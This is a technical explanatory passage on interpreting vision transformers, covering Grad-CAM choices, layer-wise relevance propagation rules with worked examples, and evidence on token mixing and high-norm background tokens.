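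### What papers mean by Grad-CAM on a transformer

A gradient-weighted map of a transformer therefore depends on which vectors the program uses and on how it combines them with the gradient. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six candidates in each layer:

- the normalized tokens that enter attention
- the attention weights
- the output of each attention head
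- the normalized tokens that enter the MLP
- the output of the MLP
- the output of the whole layer

The channel weights can come from the average gradient of the patch tokens or from the gradient of the class token. A 12-layer model already has 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 possible maps.

Wall and colleagues drew these maps for one photograph of a terrier, using a ViT-B/16 that classified it correctly. Some maps highlight the dog, others its surroundings, and a few look almost inverted. The middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. With so many maps to choose from, a researcher can pick the most convincing one, even without meaning to.

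To see how many papers specify their choice, they searched in April 2026 for work published since 2021 at the main computer vision conferences, at NeurIPS and in IEEE Access. They read about 550 candidates and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer.

| Support given for using the method on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cites only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
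| Justifies its method or cites a transformer version that it uses | 26 |
| Cites a transformer version without saying that it uses it | 18 |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 |
| Cites nothing | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 describe their own method, and the other 13 each use one of four of those methods. Six of the 13 methods work on token features and seven on attention weights. Even among these better-documented papers, five don't identify exactly which vectors or weights they used.

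Five of the seven methods that work on attention weights are closer to HiResCAM than to Grad-CAM, because they multiply each attention weight by its own gradient without averaging the gradients first. With attention pooling, the gradient of the cat score with respect to the attention weight α_i is u_i, so the product α_i u_i is the exact contribution in the third column of the table. Averaging the gradients first gives (4 + 0 − 2 + 2)/4 = 1, so the map is just the attention weights, which don't measure a token's contribution. A paper could call either procedure "Grad-CAM on the attention map".

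Such differences can also distort comparisons between methods. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) used the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map for their Grad-CAM baseline, and described this only as the best way they had found. A method that beats this baseline might not beat other versions of Grad-CAM.

The audit measures reporting, so it can't show how many of the published maps are misleading. It also covers only a few venues, and some authors may have made careful choices in code that they didn't describe. Of the 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of the method, for example to choose which patches to mask or where to start segmenting an object, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis. In those last 40 papers, an unstated choice of layer can change the results as well as the pictures.

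## Why a class activation map is the last step of relevance propagation

HiResCAM stops at the grid it is applied to, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can continue to the pixels. LRP starts from the class logit and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer in turn. In a model that ends in mean pooling and one linear layer, the first two steps of this backward pass give exactly the token contributions of a class activation map.

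### Dividing the score of one unit

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) aim to give every pixel a relevance, a number that is positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. The relevances of all the pixels should add up to the classifier's score. The method also computes a relevance for every other unit in the network.

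Take a unit j that computes y_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j, where a_i are the activations of its inputs, w_ij the weights and b_j the bias. Suppose its relevance R_j is already known. The basic rule gives input i a share in proportion to activation times weight:

R_{i←j} = (a_i w_ij / y_j) · R_j

An input that feeds several units receives a share of relevance from each, so R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}. The procedure starts by setting the relevance of the explained class to its logit and the relevance of every other class to zero. Relevance passes unchanged through nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

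Without biases, the rule satisfies conservation. The products a_i w_ij of unit j add up to y_j, so its shares add up to R_j. Summing over the whole layer gives

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j R_{i←j} = Σ_j Σ_i R_{i←j} = Σ_j R_j.

The total is therefore the same in every layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to the logit.

### From the logit to the tokens

The final classifier has a single output for the class, s = Σ_d w_d z_d + b, where z is the pooled vector. The relevance of this output is s. Channel d receives (w_d z_d / s) · s = w_d z_d. For the cat example, with pooled vector (2, 1) and weights (1, −1), the two channels receive 2 and −1. The other 0.25 of the logit stays with the bias.

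Mean pooling comes next. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat it as a linear layer whose weights are all the same positive constant, here 1/N. Token i contributes h_i,d / N to channel d, so its share of that channel's relevance is

(h_i,d / (N z_d)) · w_d z_d = w_d h_i,d / N.

Adding up the channels gives w·h_i / N, which is the token contribution of the class activation map.

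| Token | Vector | Relevance from channel 1 | Relevance from channel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | 2 | −1 | 1 |

A class activation map is LRP stopped at the last token grid, though surveys tend to present the two as separate methods. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) write in *Explainable Deep Learning* that LRP heatmaps could be more precise because LRP scores individual pixels, while a class activation map enlarges a coarse grid. That difference comes from where each method stops, since both divide the logit among the tokens in the same way.

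To go further back, LRP needs the relevance of each channel, not just each token's total. Token 2's total is zero because it has 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in the other. If this were a convolutional network in which token 2's first channel came only from the cell to its left in the layer below, and its second only from the cell to its right, LRP would pass 0.5 to the left cell and −0.5 to the right one. The class activation map is zero at token 2, although evidence for and against the class passes through it.

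Overlaying the map on the image amounts to applying one more LRP rule, the flat rule, which Samek and colleagues list among the options and which gives every input an equal share. If each token's relevance is spread equally over the 256 pixels of its patch, the pixel values still add up to 1. This leaves out everything the network computed between the pixels and the last tokens. Mucsányi and colleagues call the step from grid cells to pixels "a huge leap of trust", though they accept it as a rough approximation for convolutional networks, which preserve location from layer to layer.

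LRP also works for heads where the plain class activation map fails. When there is a normalization layer between pooling and the classifier, LRP usually freezes the layer's scale, so the corrected contributions computed earlier for such models are also relevances. For max pooling, Samek and colleagues give all of a channel's relevance to the token with the largest value in that channel. In the four-token example, where max pooling gave a logit of 2.25, the two channels receive relevances of 4 and −2. Token 1 gets the 4, and either token 2 or token 3 gets the −2, because they tie for the largest value in the second channel. These relevances and the bias add up to the logit, whereas the tokens' local logits did not.

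### What biases and the stabilizer absorb

If unit j has a bias, the shares of its relevance add up to R_j (1 − b_j / y_j). The bias absorbs the rest, or adds relevance if b_j / y_j is negative. In the cat example, the classifier's bias absorbs 0.25 of the 1.25. In a deep network, every layer with biases can lose or gain some relevance this way.

Bach and colleagues suggest that the bias's share can be redistributed to the inputs if necessary, but there is more than one way to do it. Dividing the 0.25 equally between the two channels gives the tokens 1.063, 0.094, −0.438 and 0.531, which differs slightly from dividing it equally among the tokens. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, leave the bias out of the rule's denominator. The inputs then share the whole 1.25 in proportion to their contributions, and the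 tokens receive 1.25, 0, −0.625 and 0.625. At the classifier, this only makes the map 25% stronger. Deeper in the network, the factor differs from unit to unit, so this choice can change which regions look bright.

The basic rule has another problem when y_j is close to zero, because the shares can become enormous. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as y_j:

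R_{i←j} = a_i w_ij / (y_j + ε · sign(y_j)) · R_j

The stabilizer also absorbs relevance. With a deliberately large ε of 0.25 at the cat classifier, the channels receive 1.667 and −0.833, and the tokens receive 0.833, 0, −0.417 and 0.417. The token relevances have the same pattern as the class activation map, but they sum to 0.833 instead of 1.

"Lynx" has weights (1, −2) and no bias. Its channel contributions are 2 and −2, so its logit is zero and the basic rule gives 0/0. With any stabilizer, every token receives zero relevance and the map is blank. But the token contributions are 1, −0.5, −1 and 0.5, which show strong evidence both for and against the class. The formula w·h_i / N gives these values because the logit cancels before any division. Code that computes relevance layer by layer doesn't cancel the logit, so its results can differ from the formula's even where the two are algebraically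 equal.

Samek and colleagues consider this loss of relevance useful further down the network. When the contributions to a unit are weak or contradict each other, the stabilizer removes much of the unit's relevance, which makes the heatmap sparser and less noisy.

### Different maps with the same sum

Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and note that several algorithms can satisfy them. Their example of a bad one divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. Every input then gets the same sign as the score, even if its contribution had the opposite sign.

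Other rules deliberately depart from the basic one. The gamma rule gives positive weights more influence by replacing each weight w_ij with w_ij + γ max(0, w_ij) in both the numerator and the denominator. Without the bias, the score to divide is 1. With γ = 0.25, the cat weights become (1.25, −1) and the channel contributions become 2.5 and −1, which sum to 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 gives the channels 1.667 and −0.667. The mean-pooling weights are all positive and equal, so the gamma rule changes nothing there, and the tokens receive 0.833, 0.083, −0.333 and 0.417.

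As γ grows, the negative weights matter less, and in the limit only positive contributions receive relevance. This positive-only rule is also a special case of a rule by Bach and colleagues that treats positive and negative contributions separately and scales each by a manually chosen factor.

| Rule at the classifier | Channels | Tokens 1 to 4 | Sum | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2, −1 | 1, 0, −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | (0, 0) |
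| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.667, −0.667 | 0.833, 0.083, −0.333, 0.417 | 1 | (0.33, 0.33) |
| Positive-only | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 1 | (1, 1) |

All three maps conserve the score. Token 2 is neutral in the first, slightly positive in the second, and as bright as token 4 in the third. Token 3, which lowers the cat score, is missing from the third map. Nishankar and colleagues regard conservation as what separates a relevance map from a heuristic. Conservation excludes maps with an arbitrary total, but it can't be used to choose between these three.

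The last column shows where the difference comes from. Deep Taylor decomposition, the theory Samek and colleagues use to justify the rules, credits each input of a unit with its weight times its distance from a reference point. Measured from (0, 0), the pooled vector (2, 1) gives 2 × 1 and 1 × (−1), which is the basic rule. Measured from (0.33, 0.33), it gives 1.667 and −0.667, and from (1, 1) it gives 1 and 0. Each of these references has a cat score of zero before the bias, so each split adds up to 1. The point (5, 5) also scores zero, so conservation allows its split of −3 and 4 as well, although the signs are the wrong way round.

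Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions such as the very top layers of a network. In a deep network, it follows the gradient, which changes erratically between nearly identical images, so the heatmap is noisy. They advise the epsilon rule for the upper layers and rules that favour positive contributions for the convolutional layers below. To explain why a network recognized a rooster, for example, they use the epsilon rule in the two fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers.

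At the classifier, the basic rule seems clearly the best choice. The logit is linear there, so there is no noise to smooth out. Setting token 3 to zero raises the cat logit by 0.5, which matches the basic rule's −0.5 but not the gamma rule's −0.333. Another reason to avoid the gamma rule on a transformer's final tokens is that its theory assumes non-negative inputs, as after a ReLU, while these tokens usually contain both positive and negative values. For example, an input of −2 with a weight of 1 contributes −2, but with γ = 0.25 this becomes −2.5, so a rule meant to favour evidence for the class strengthens evidence against it.

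### Is LRP just gradient times input?

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the epsilon rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient if all the network's nonlinear functions are ReLUs. The equality is exact for the basic rule, where ε is zero. The proof works backwards through the network one layer at a time.

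1. At the output, the relevance of the logit is s, and the gradient of s with respect to itself is 1, so relevance equals value times gradient.
2. Suppose this holds for the units of some layer, so that R_j = y_j · ∂s/∂y_j. In the basic rule, y_j then cancels, and R_i = Σ_j a_i w_ij · ∂s/∂y_j. By the chain rule, that is a_i · ∂s/∂a_i.
3. An active ReLU has a slope of 1 and leaves its input unchanged, so value times gradient is the same on both sides of it. An inactive one has a slope of 0, and both are zero.

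The equivalence holds for networks with biases if the calculation includes the bias terms. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier proof, sets this condition, which means that y_j in the denominator must contain b_j. If the formula leaves the bias out, as in the version of Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, the cancellation in step 2 fails. Ancona and colleagues do require a network without biases, but for a different result, the equivalence between the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT, a method that explains how the output differs from the output for a reference input.

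In a ReLU network without biases, conservation is not an advantage of LRP over gradient times input, because both have it. Doubling every pixel value doubles the logit, and more generally f(tx) = t f(x) for positive t. Differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives x·∇f(x) = f(x), so gradient times input adds up to the logit.

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues conclude that the equivalence calls the usefulness of LRP into question. That seems right for the basic rule on a ReLU network. One ordinary backward pass provides everything in such a heatmap, and HiResCAM applied to any layer gives the basic rule's relevance at that layer, summed over channels. But LRP is broader than the basic rule. Bach and colleagues stress that it needs no derivatives and works even with discontinuous functions. The gamma and positive-only rules give different maps from the gradient even in ReLU networks, as the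 table shows.

The two also differ when the network uses nonlinear functions other than ReLU. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP replaces the slope of the function with the ratio of its output to its input. For ReLU, the ratio equals the slope. For a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, an input of 0.01 gives an output of about 0.50, so the ratio is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. On networks that recognize handwritten digits, they found that with functions like the sigmoid, whose output isn't zero when the input is zero, the epsilon rule concentrated the relevance on a few pixels and failed to give meaningful maps.

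The MLPs of vision transformers mostly use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. GELU is zero at zero, and the ratio of its output to its input stays between 0 and 1, but this ratio differs from the slope. For an input of −1, the output is −0.159 and the ratio is 0.159, while the slope is −0.083. LRP and gradient times input therefore give this unit relevances of opposite sign. Normalization layers increase the difference between the two methods, because the gradient includes the input's effect on the divisor, while LRP normally treats the divisor as a constant.

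Arras and colleagues measured how much this matters in language transformers. They had models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, explained the difference between the two logits, and checked whether the explanation picked out the verb's subject. In GPT-2 small, LRP placed part of the subject among the two highest-scoring tokens in 74% of the sentences. Gradient times input did so in 26%, about the same as random scores (28%). In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the figures were 69% for LRP, 37% for gradient times input and 24% for random scores. LRP also beat gradient times input on two of the three other measures in all six models tested. On the third, which checks only the sign of each token's score, gradient times input did better but stayed fairly close to chance, and Arras and colleagues consider that measure inadequate.

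The comparison uses text models and changes the rules for attention, normalization and activation functions together, so we can't tell which change makes the difference. Still, it is good evidence that LRP and gradient times input are separate methods on transformers.

In code, the difference between LRP and gradient times input can be small. Arras and colleagues prove that the basic rule, the positive-only rule and the rules for transformer layers can all be computed as gradient times input after a few changes to the network. The changes leave every output the same but treat certain factors, such as the ratio in GELU, as constants, which is what distinguishes LRP from ordinary gradient times input. Computing LRP this way also avoids the division that made the lynx map blank.

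### Relevance as channel weights

Relevance can also serve as the channel weight in a class activation map. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) treats a weighted sum of feature maps as the common form of these methods. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, while Relevance-CAM (2021) uses the channel's relevance, summed over all positions.

In the cat example, relevances from the basic rule give the weights 2 and −1. The map becomes 8, 2, −2 and 4, compared with 4, 0, −2 and 2 for the ordinary class activation map, so token 2 changes from neutral to positive. The relevance of a channel, w_d z_d, already contains its average activation, so multiplying by the feature map counts the activation twice. The values no longer add up to the logit, even after division by N. Like Grad-CAM, Relevance-CAM can highlight positions that the later layers ignore.

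## Does a token's score belong to its own patch?

A class activation map draws each token's contribution over the token's own patch, as if the evidence in h_i had come from there. Token mixing can bring in evidence from other patches, even though the sum over the tokens stays exact.

Suppose patch 4 in the running example shows a blank wall, token 4 enters the last layer as (0, 0), and the last layer changes only token 4. Half of token 4's attention goes to token 1 and half to itself, so it becomes 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0) = (2, 0). The final tokens are the same four as before, so the map and the cat logit of 1.25 are also unchanged.

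| Patch | Contribution of its final token | Contribution by origin of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Both columns satisfy conservation, but only the map assigns any of the score to the wall. Setting patch 1's vector to zero before the last layer would lower the logit by 1.5, with the attention weights held fixed. The wall's vector is already zero, so its pixels add nothing to the score.

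### Overlapping filters and global attention

Overlapping filters also make a convolutional cell depend on more than the square beneath it. In ResNet-50, a cell's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, is more than 400 pixels wide, so in a 224-pixel image any cell could in principle respond to any pixel.

In practice, the nearby pixels matter most. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured this with the gradient of the central cell with respect to the pixels, averaged over 32 images. In a ResNet, the area with a clear effect was local and grew gradually from layer to layer. In a vision transformer, it became much more global about halfway through the network, but the central patch still stood out because residual connections carry its vector forward. The central patch stood out far less in the output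 of attention alone, before the residual addition.

Mucsányi and colleagues warn that class activation mapping might be "localizing more than it should" even for convolutional networks. A network trained on pixel labels learns to keep each cell's content close to its position, but a classifier trains only on whole-image labels, which don't require this. They still accept the maps for convolutional networks because those networks' features move when the object moves. They see no such support for transformers and predict in their textbook: "Most likely, CAM would not work well for Visual Transformers".

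Raghu and colleagues compared each final token with the input patches, using a measure of similarity between sets of vectors. In models that classify from a class token, most patch tokens were most similar to their own patch, even in the last block. This link to position was much weaker in models that use mean pooling, so the concern is greatest for the models in which the sum is exact. They also fitted new classifiers to ten examples per class. In a mean-pooled model, a classifier using a single token from the last layers did about as well as one using the average of all the tokens. Mean pooling probably encourages this because every token feeds the classifier directly, so the loss falls if each one carries evidence for the class.

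Class-token models can also mix information heavily across patches. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) applied a model's classifier to single patch tokens from the last layer. A single token classified 75.75% of the validation images correctly on average, and 80.16% at the best position. The paper concludes that the last layer leaves all tokens with roughly identical information. If the tokens were exactly identical, a map of their scores would be flat. Raghu and colleagues got poor results from the patch tokens of their class-token models, but they used different models and fitted new classifiers, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

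### Testing local predictions against object boxes

Karjauv's covering experiment also included networks other than Swin, MaxViT and ResNet-50. Each network processes three versions of every photograph: unchanged, with the background covered, and with the object covered. The experiment records each cell's top prediction, and a cell counts as an object cell if any part of it falls inside a box around the labelled object.

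Five of the eight networks in the table are standard pretrained classifiers. ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer are the linear-classifier versions from Karjauv's comparison of linear and three-layer classifiers. The last row is a pretrained model that classifies from its class token. The detection columns give the share of images in which at least one cell of the given kind has the right class as its top prediction.

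| Network | Object cells with the right class | Detected in an object cell | Detected in a background cell | Same, with the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 44.0% | 93.7% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 33.7% | 94.3% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 58.3% | 94.7% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin (attention) | 75.2% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
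| MaxViT (convolution and attention) | 77.3% | 94.8% | 90.3% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 52.8% | 87.3% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| ViT-S/32 (mean pooling) | 49.7% | 89.6% | 71.9% | 22.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (class token) | 72.7% | 90.8% | 86.2% | 24.4% |

The textbook's prediction fails if we judge a map by whether it finds the object. All five standard classifiers detect the right class inside the box in more than 90% of images, and Swin and MaxViT label far more of the object cells correctly than the convolutional networks do. The prediction holds up better in the background. In Swin and MaxViT, a background cell is labeled with the object's class almost as often as an object cell is, so finding the class in a cell is weak evidence that the object is there.

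Covering the object lowers the background figure far more in Swin and MaxViT than in ResNet-50, but the difference is less clear for convolutional networks in general. The figure falls by 30.7 points in EfficientNet and by 45.9 in ResNet-18, and the latter is close to the 49.8-point drop in the small vision transformer. Overlapping filters can evidently also carry an object's evidence outside its box.

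The class-token model has the largest drop, 61.8 points. Its local predictions are only probes, yet they identify the object well, so good agreement with the boxes is not evidence that a grid of scores adds up to the model's decision.

Some cells get the wrong class for reasons other than mixing. ImageNet classifiers have no background class, so even a cell over empty sky is assigned one of 1,000 object classes. Karjauv tried to filter out such cells by discarding uncertain predictions, but this also removed correct ones. In Swin, one setting lowered background detection only from 89.2% to 85.7%, while the share of correct object cells fell from 75.2% to 70.7%.

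The local predictions can also recover evidence that averaging hides. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers usually get wrong, MaxViT classifies 23.3% of images correctly, but the right class is the top prediction of at least one cell in 56.9%. For ResNet-50, the figures are 7.2% and 38.9%. A grid of 49 cells has many chances to hit the right class, so top-5 accuracy is a fairer comparison. It is 49.2% for MaxViT and 24.8% for ResNet-50, still below the cell figures, which suggests that evidence for a small object often gets lost in the average.

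Karjauv also built artificial images whose backgrounds don't reveal the label. Each contained three to five geometric shapes from 20 classes, placed at random, and the training label named only one of them, chosen at random. The best possible accuracy is about (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/3 = 26%, and both ResNet-18 and a small mean-pooled vision transformer came close to it. ResNet-18 assigned 94% of the object cells to a shape that was really there. The transformer did so for 63% after 32 epochs of training, but only 35.5% after 74. Karjauv attributes the transformer's weak result to a light training recipe and doesn't use it to rank the two designs. The decline would be expected if attention gradually spread each shape's evidence over the grid, since the loss doesn't reward keeping it in place, but ordinary overfitting could also explain it.

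### The same test on frozen encoders

Karjauv tested whether local evidence depends on training for classification by freezing encoders trained in other ways and fitting a linear classifier to their pooled output. Karjauv trained the classifier on MS-COCO, which has images of everyday scenes with 80 object classes and an outline around each object. The training used one label per image, although most images contain several objects.

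| Frozen encoder | Image accuracy, top-1 | Object cells with the right class | Detected in a background cell | Same, with the object covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1, ViT-B/16 | 44.2% | 16.1% | 90.5% | 84.2% |
| DINOv1, ResNet-50 | 45.9% | 59.0% | 83.8% | 77.4% |
| MAE, ViT-B/16 | 40.2% | 54.7% | 81.8% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 46.5% | 61.8% | 88.8% | 73.3% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B/14 | 47.7% | 69.0% | 93.2% | 77.1% |
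| DINOv3, ViT-B/16 | 47.7% | 77.9% | 91.1% | 75.4% |

The DINOv1 transformer classifies whole images nearly as well as the DINOv3 one, but only 16.1% of its object cells have the right class, compared with 77.9% for DINOv3. Image accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how useful a token map will be. The training method can't fully explain the low score, because the ResNet-50 trained with DINOv1 reaches 59.0%.

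The background columns are much weaker evidence here than on ImageNet. If 150 background cells each guessed at random and independently among 80 classes, at least one would hit the right class in 1 − (79/80)¹⁵⁰ = 85% of images. With 25 background cells and 1,000 classes, as on ImageNet, that would happen in only 2.5% of images. Real predictions aren't random or independent, but a figure near 85% need not mean that the model recognizes the scene. The classifiers for these encoders also rescale each vector to length 1, so the local scores don't average exactly to the image's score.

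### Classes recognized from context

For some ImageNet classes, the surroundings are enough for Swin to predict the class. In every basketball photograph, at least one background cell predicts "basketball", and this remains true in 96% of them after Karjauv covers the ball. The images suggest that players and the court trigger the prediction. The figures are the same for "bearskin", the tall fur hat of ceremonial guards, where military uniforms seem to trigger it. A "basketball" map that highlights the court is therefore correct, because the evidence comes from the court itself.

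But covering an object can also create evidence. In ResNet-50, covering the object made background cells predict the right class more often for some classes. The share of images in which they did so rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider.

Karjauv tested this on one photograph of a spider in its web. In the original image, the cells over the web predicted "spider web", but several switched to "garden spider" when the spider was covered. In this image, the cover itself caused the switch, rather than the model inferring a spider from its web. When an image generator removed the spider and filled in the gap, the web cells still predicted "spider web". Covering the same area of this spiderless image made cells switch to "garden spider" again, whatever the colour of the cover.

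That is a single photograph, and Karjauv leaves open why a blank shape should suggest a spider, but it makes the last column of the ImageNet table uncertain. Swin's 35.8% includes real context and may include artefacts of covering the object. The fall from 89.2% is harder to attribute to such artefacts, unless covering the object disturbs the background tokens so much that they stop working normally. Karjauv asks for caution in reading these measurements because of this possibility.

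### High-norm tokens in plain background

Some background tokens carry evidence for the class. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few patch tokens in large vision transformers have norms roughly ten times those of the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens had a norm above 150, while most others stayed below 100. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They were mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

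Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers predicted a token's position correctly in 22.8% of cases for high-norm tokens and 41.7% for normal tokens, and high-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing their patch's pixels. But high-norm tokens were better for identifying what the image shows. The gap was small on ImageNet, at 69.0% against 65.8%, and much larger on finer distinctions such as car models, at 85.2% against 10.8%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image.

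High-norm tokens distort a class activation map most in networks that average tokens before normalizing, because each token then contributes in proportion to its length. In a grid of 196 tokens, four tokens ten times as long as the others would make up 17% of the total length (40 of 232 units). A strong score from one of them could make every other patch nearly black in the displayed map.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes adding a few learned tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch and that the model discards at the output. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three kinds of model trained with registers. On one benchmark, a method that finds objects from the patch features located the object in 55.4% of images with DINOv2, up from 35.3% without registers. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

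These high-norm tokens can be removed from the image patches without retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces them in an OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6. Copying each neuron's highest activation to another position, and setting the neuron to zero everywhere else, moves the high-norm tokens there. This works for arbitrary patches and for an added token outside the image that starts as all zeros. Moving them to the added token left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy within 0.1 points of the original, whereas switching the neurons off without a replacement lowered it by about 20%. Accuracy therefore depends on the stored information, but not on which patch holds it.

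Moving these tokens also changes what the model can recognize. CLIP misclassifies many photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them. Jiang and colleagues reduced the success rate of these typographic attacks from 50.5% to 7.5% by moving the high-norm tokens onto the text. When the model uses a patch's token for storage, the token loses the patch's own content, so its score in a token map can't describe what the patch shows.

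The pattern varies between architectures. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with more models and compared the 2% of tokens with the highest norms to the rest. They found high-norm tokens in small models too, including the base size of OpenCLIP, but not in the small DINOv2. The table shows how often a classifier trained on each kind of token predicts the correct ImageNet class.

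| Model | Whole-image vector | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 81.56% | 50.04% | 68.33% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 81.08% | 69.18% | 78.96% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 75.77% | 59.22% | 69.48% |
| DINOv2, small | 74.81% | 55.61% | 57.00% |
| Swin, small (mean pooling) | 82.01% | 74.12% | 76.16% |
| PVT, b2 (mean pooling) | 80.89% | 69.29% | 63.54% |

In Swin, the longest tokens classify images only slightly better than normal tokens, and they cluster on coherent parts of the image instead of appearing as isolated spots. In PVT, another mean-pooled transformer that shrinks its grid in stages, the longest tokens classify worse than normal ones. Normal tokens in both models classify well on their own, so both models seem to spread information about the whole image over most of their tokens. Removing a few long tokens therefore wouldn't make their maps local.

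Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reach a different view of the long tokens in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a few recognizable features, and found mostly background and texture in the long tokens and object-level concepts in the registers. Removing the strongest features of the long tokens barely changed the model's output. However, they studied layer 8 of the small DINOv2, which has no distinct group of high-norm tokens according to both Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues. They selected the longest 2.37% of tokens anyway, so the result gives little evidence about the storage tokens of large models.

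### Bright background without high norms

Registers may not fix the background problem. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, score each patch by the similarity between its token and the vector for the whole image. The best-scoring patch lies inside the object's box in 68.4% of images for a ResNet and 42.7% for a vision transformer. With registers, the high norms are gone, but the transformer's figure is 41.5%. For OpenCLIP, registers lower the figure from 39.8% to 37.6%. This similarity isn't a class activation map, but the same question about background tokens applies to both.

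Shi and colleagues' experiments connect the bright background to token mixing. They trained small vision transformers in which tokens could attend only within small windows. With windows in every layer, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Mixing tokens across the whole image thus helps the model classify but makes its token scores less local. Shi and colleagues call this effect lazy aggregation. Most patches in a photograph are background, and training on a label for the whole image does not require the model to keep evidence about the object in the object's own patches.

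Their method instead changes how the model pools. For each channel, it averages only the K tokens whose values change least under a smoothing filter. In a transformer with 49 tokens, K = 7 gave 64.8% accuracy, against 64.3% for ordinary mean pooling, and the share of images with a correctly located object rose from 15.3% to 32.1%. With the selection fixed, the logit still splits among the tokens, and token i contributes w_d h_i,d / K for every channel d that selects it.

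*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) splits the class token's attention output into a sum over patches and a sum over registers. A map of patch contributions shows only the first sum, so if most of the evidence comes from the registers, the map can look clean while leaving out much of the score.

### An error, or a true report?

Suppose a car classifier's map is bright over a patch of road. We could read the map as wrong, because the car and not the road identifies the picture, or as right, because the token over the road holds evidence for "car" that the classifier adds to the score.

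The arithmetic supports the second reading for models with an exact sum. Jiang and colleagues' experiments also support it, since accuracy dropped sharply when they removed stored information from the model altogether. But people usually draw these maps to learn which part of the photograph mattered, rather than where the network keeps its intermediate results, and the map can be badly wrong about that. Shi and colleagues covered up to 70% of each image's patches, choosing the highest-scoring ones, without lowering the accuracy of a ViT-B/16. Covering the lowest-scoring 70% lowered it by up to 60 points.

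This result shows that the pixels under the bright patches were dispensable. It doesn't show that the bright tokens were useless, because the object stayed visible and attention could write evidence of it into other tokens. The scores therefore correctly describe tokens, and reading them as scores for pixels is a mistake.

The distinction matters most to an auditor looking for shortcuts. A bright road in the map may mean that the model relies on roads, as in the textbook's example of cars photographed on highways, or that it has stored evidence from the car in a plain patch of road. The map looks the same in both cases. The auditor can tell them apart by tracing the bright cell's score back to the pixels, or by covering the road and the car in turn and checking the road token's score each time. The score should disappear only when the road is covered if it comes from a shortcut, and only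 when the car is covered if it comes from stored evidence. The running example is the second case, because token 4 keeps its score when its own patch is blank and loses it when patch 1 is blank.

The cover may also produce the class by itself, as in the spider photograph, so the test needs Karjauv's control, which applies the same cover to an image without the object.

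## Carrying relevance through attention layers to the pixels

To trace a bright cell's score back to the patches that contributed to it, LRP has to continue from the last token grid through the transformer's earlier layers. The query, key, value and output matrices and the two MLP matrices are all linear layers, so the rules of LRP apply to them directly. Relevance usually passes through GELU unchanged, as it does through ReLU. The attention step between the attention matrices needs new rules, and the published methods differ mainly in which rules they use for it.

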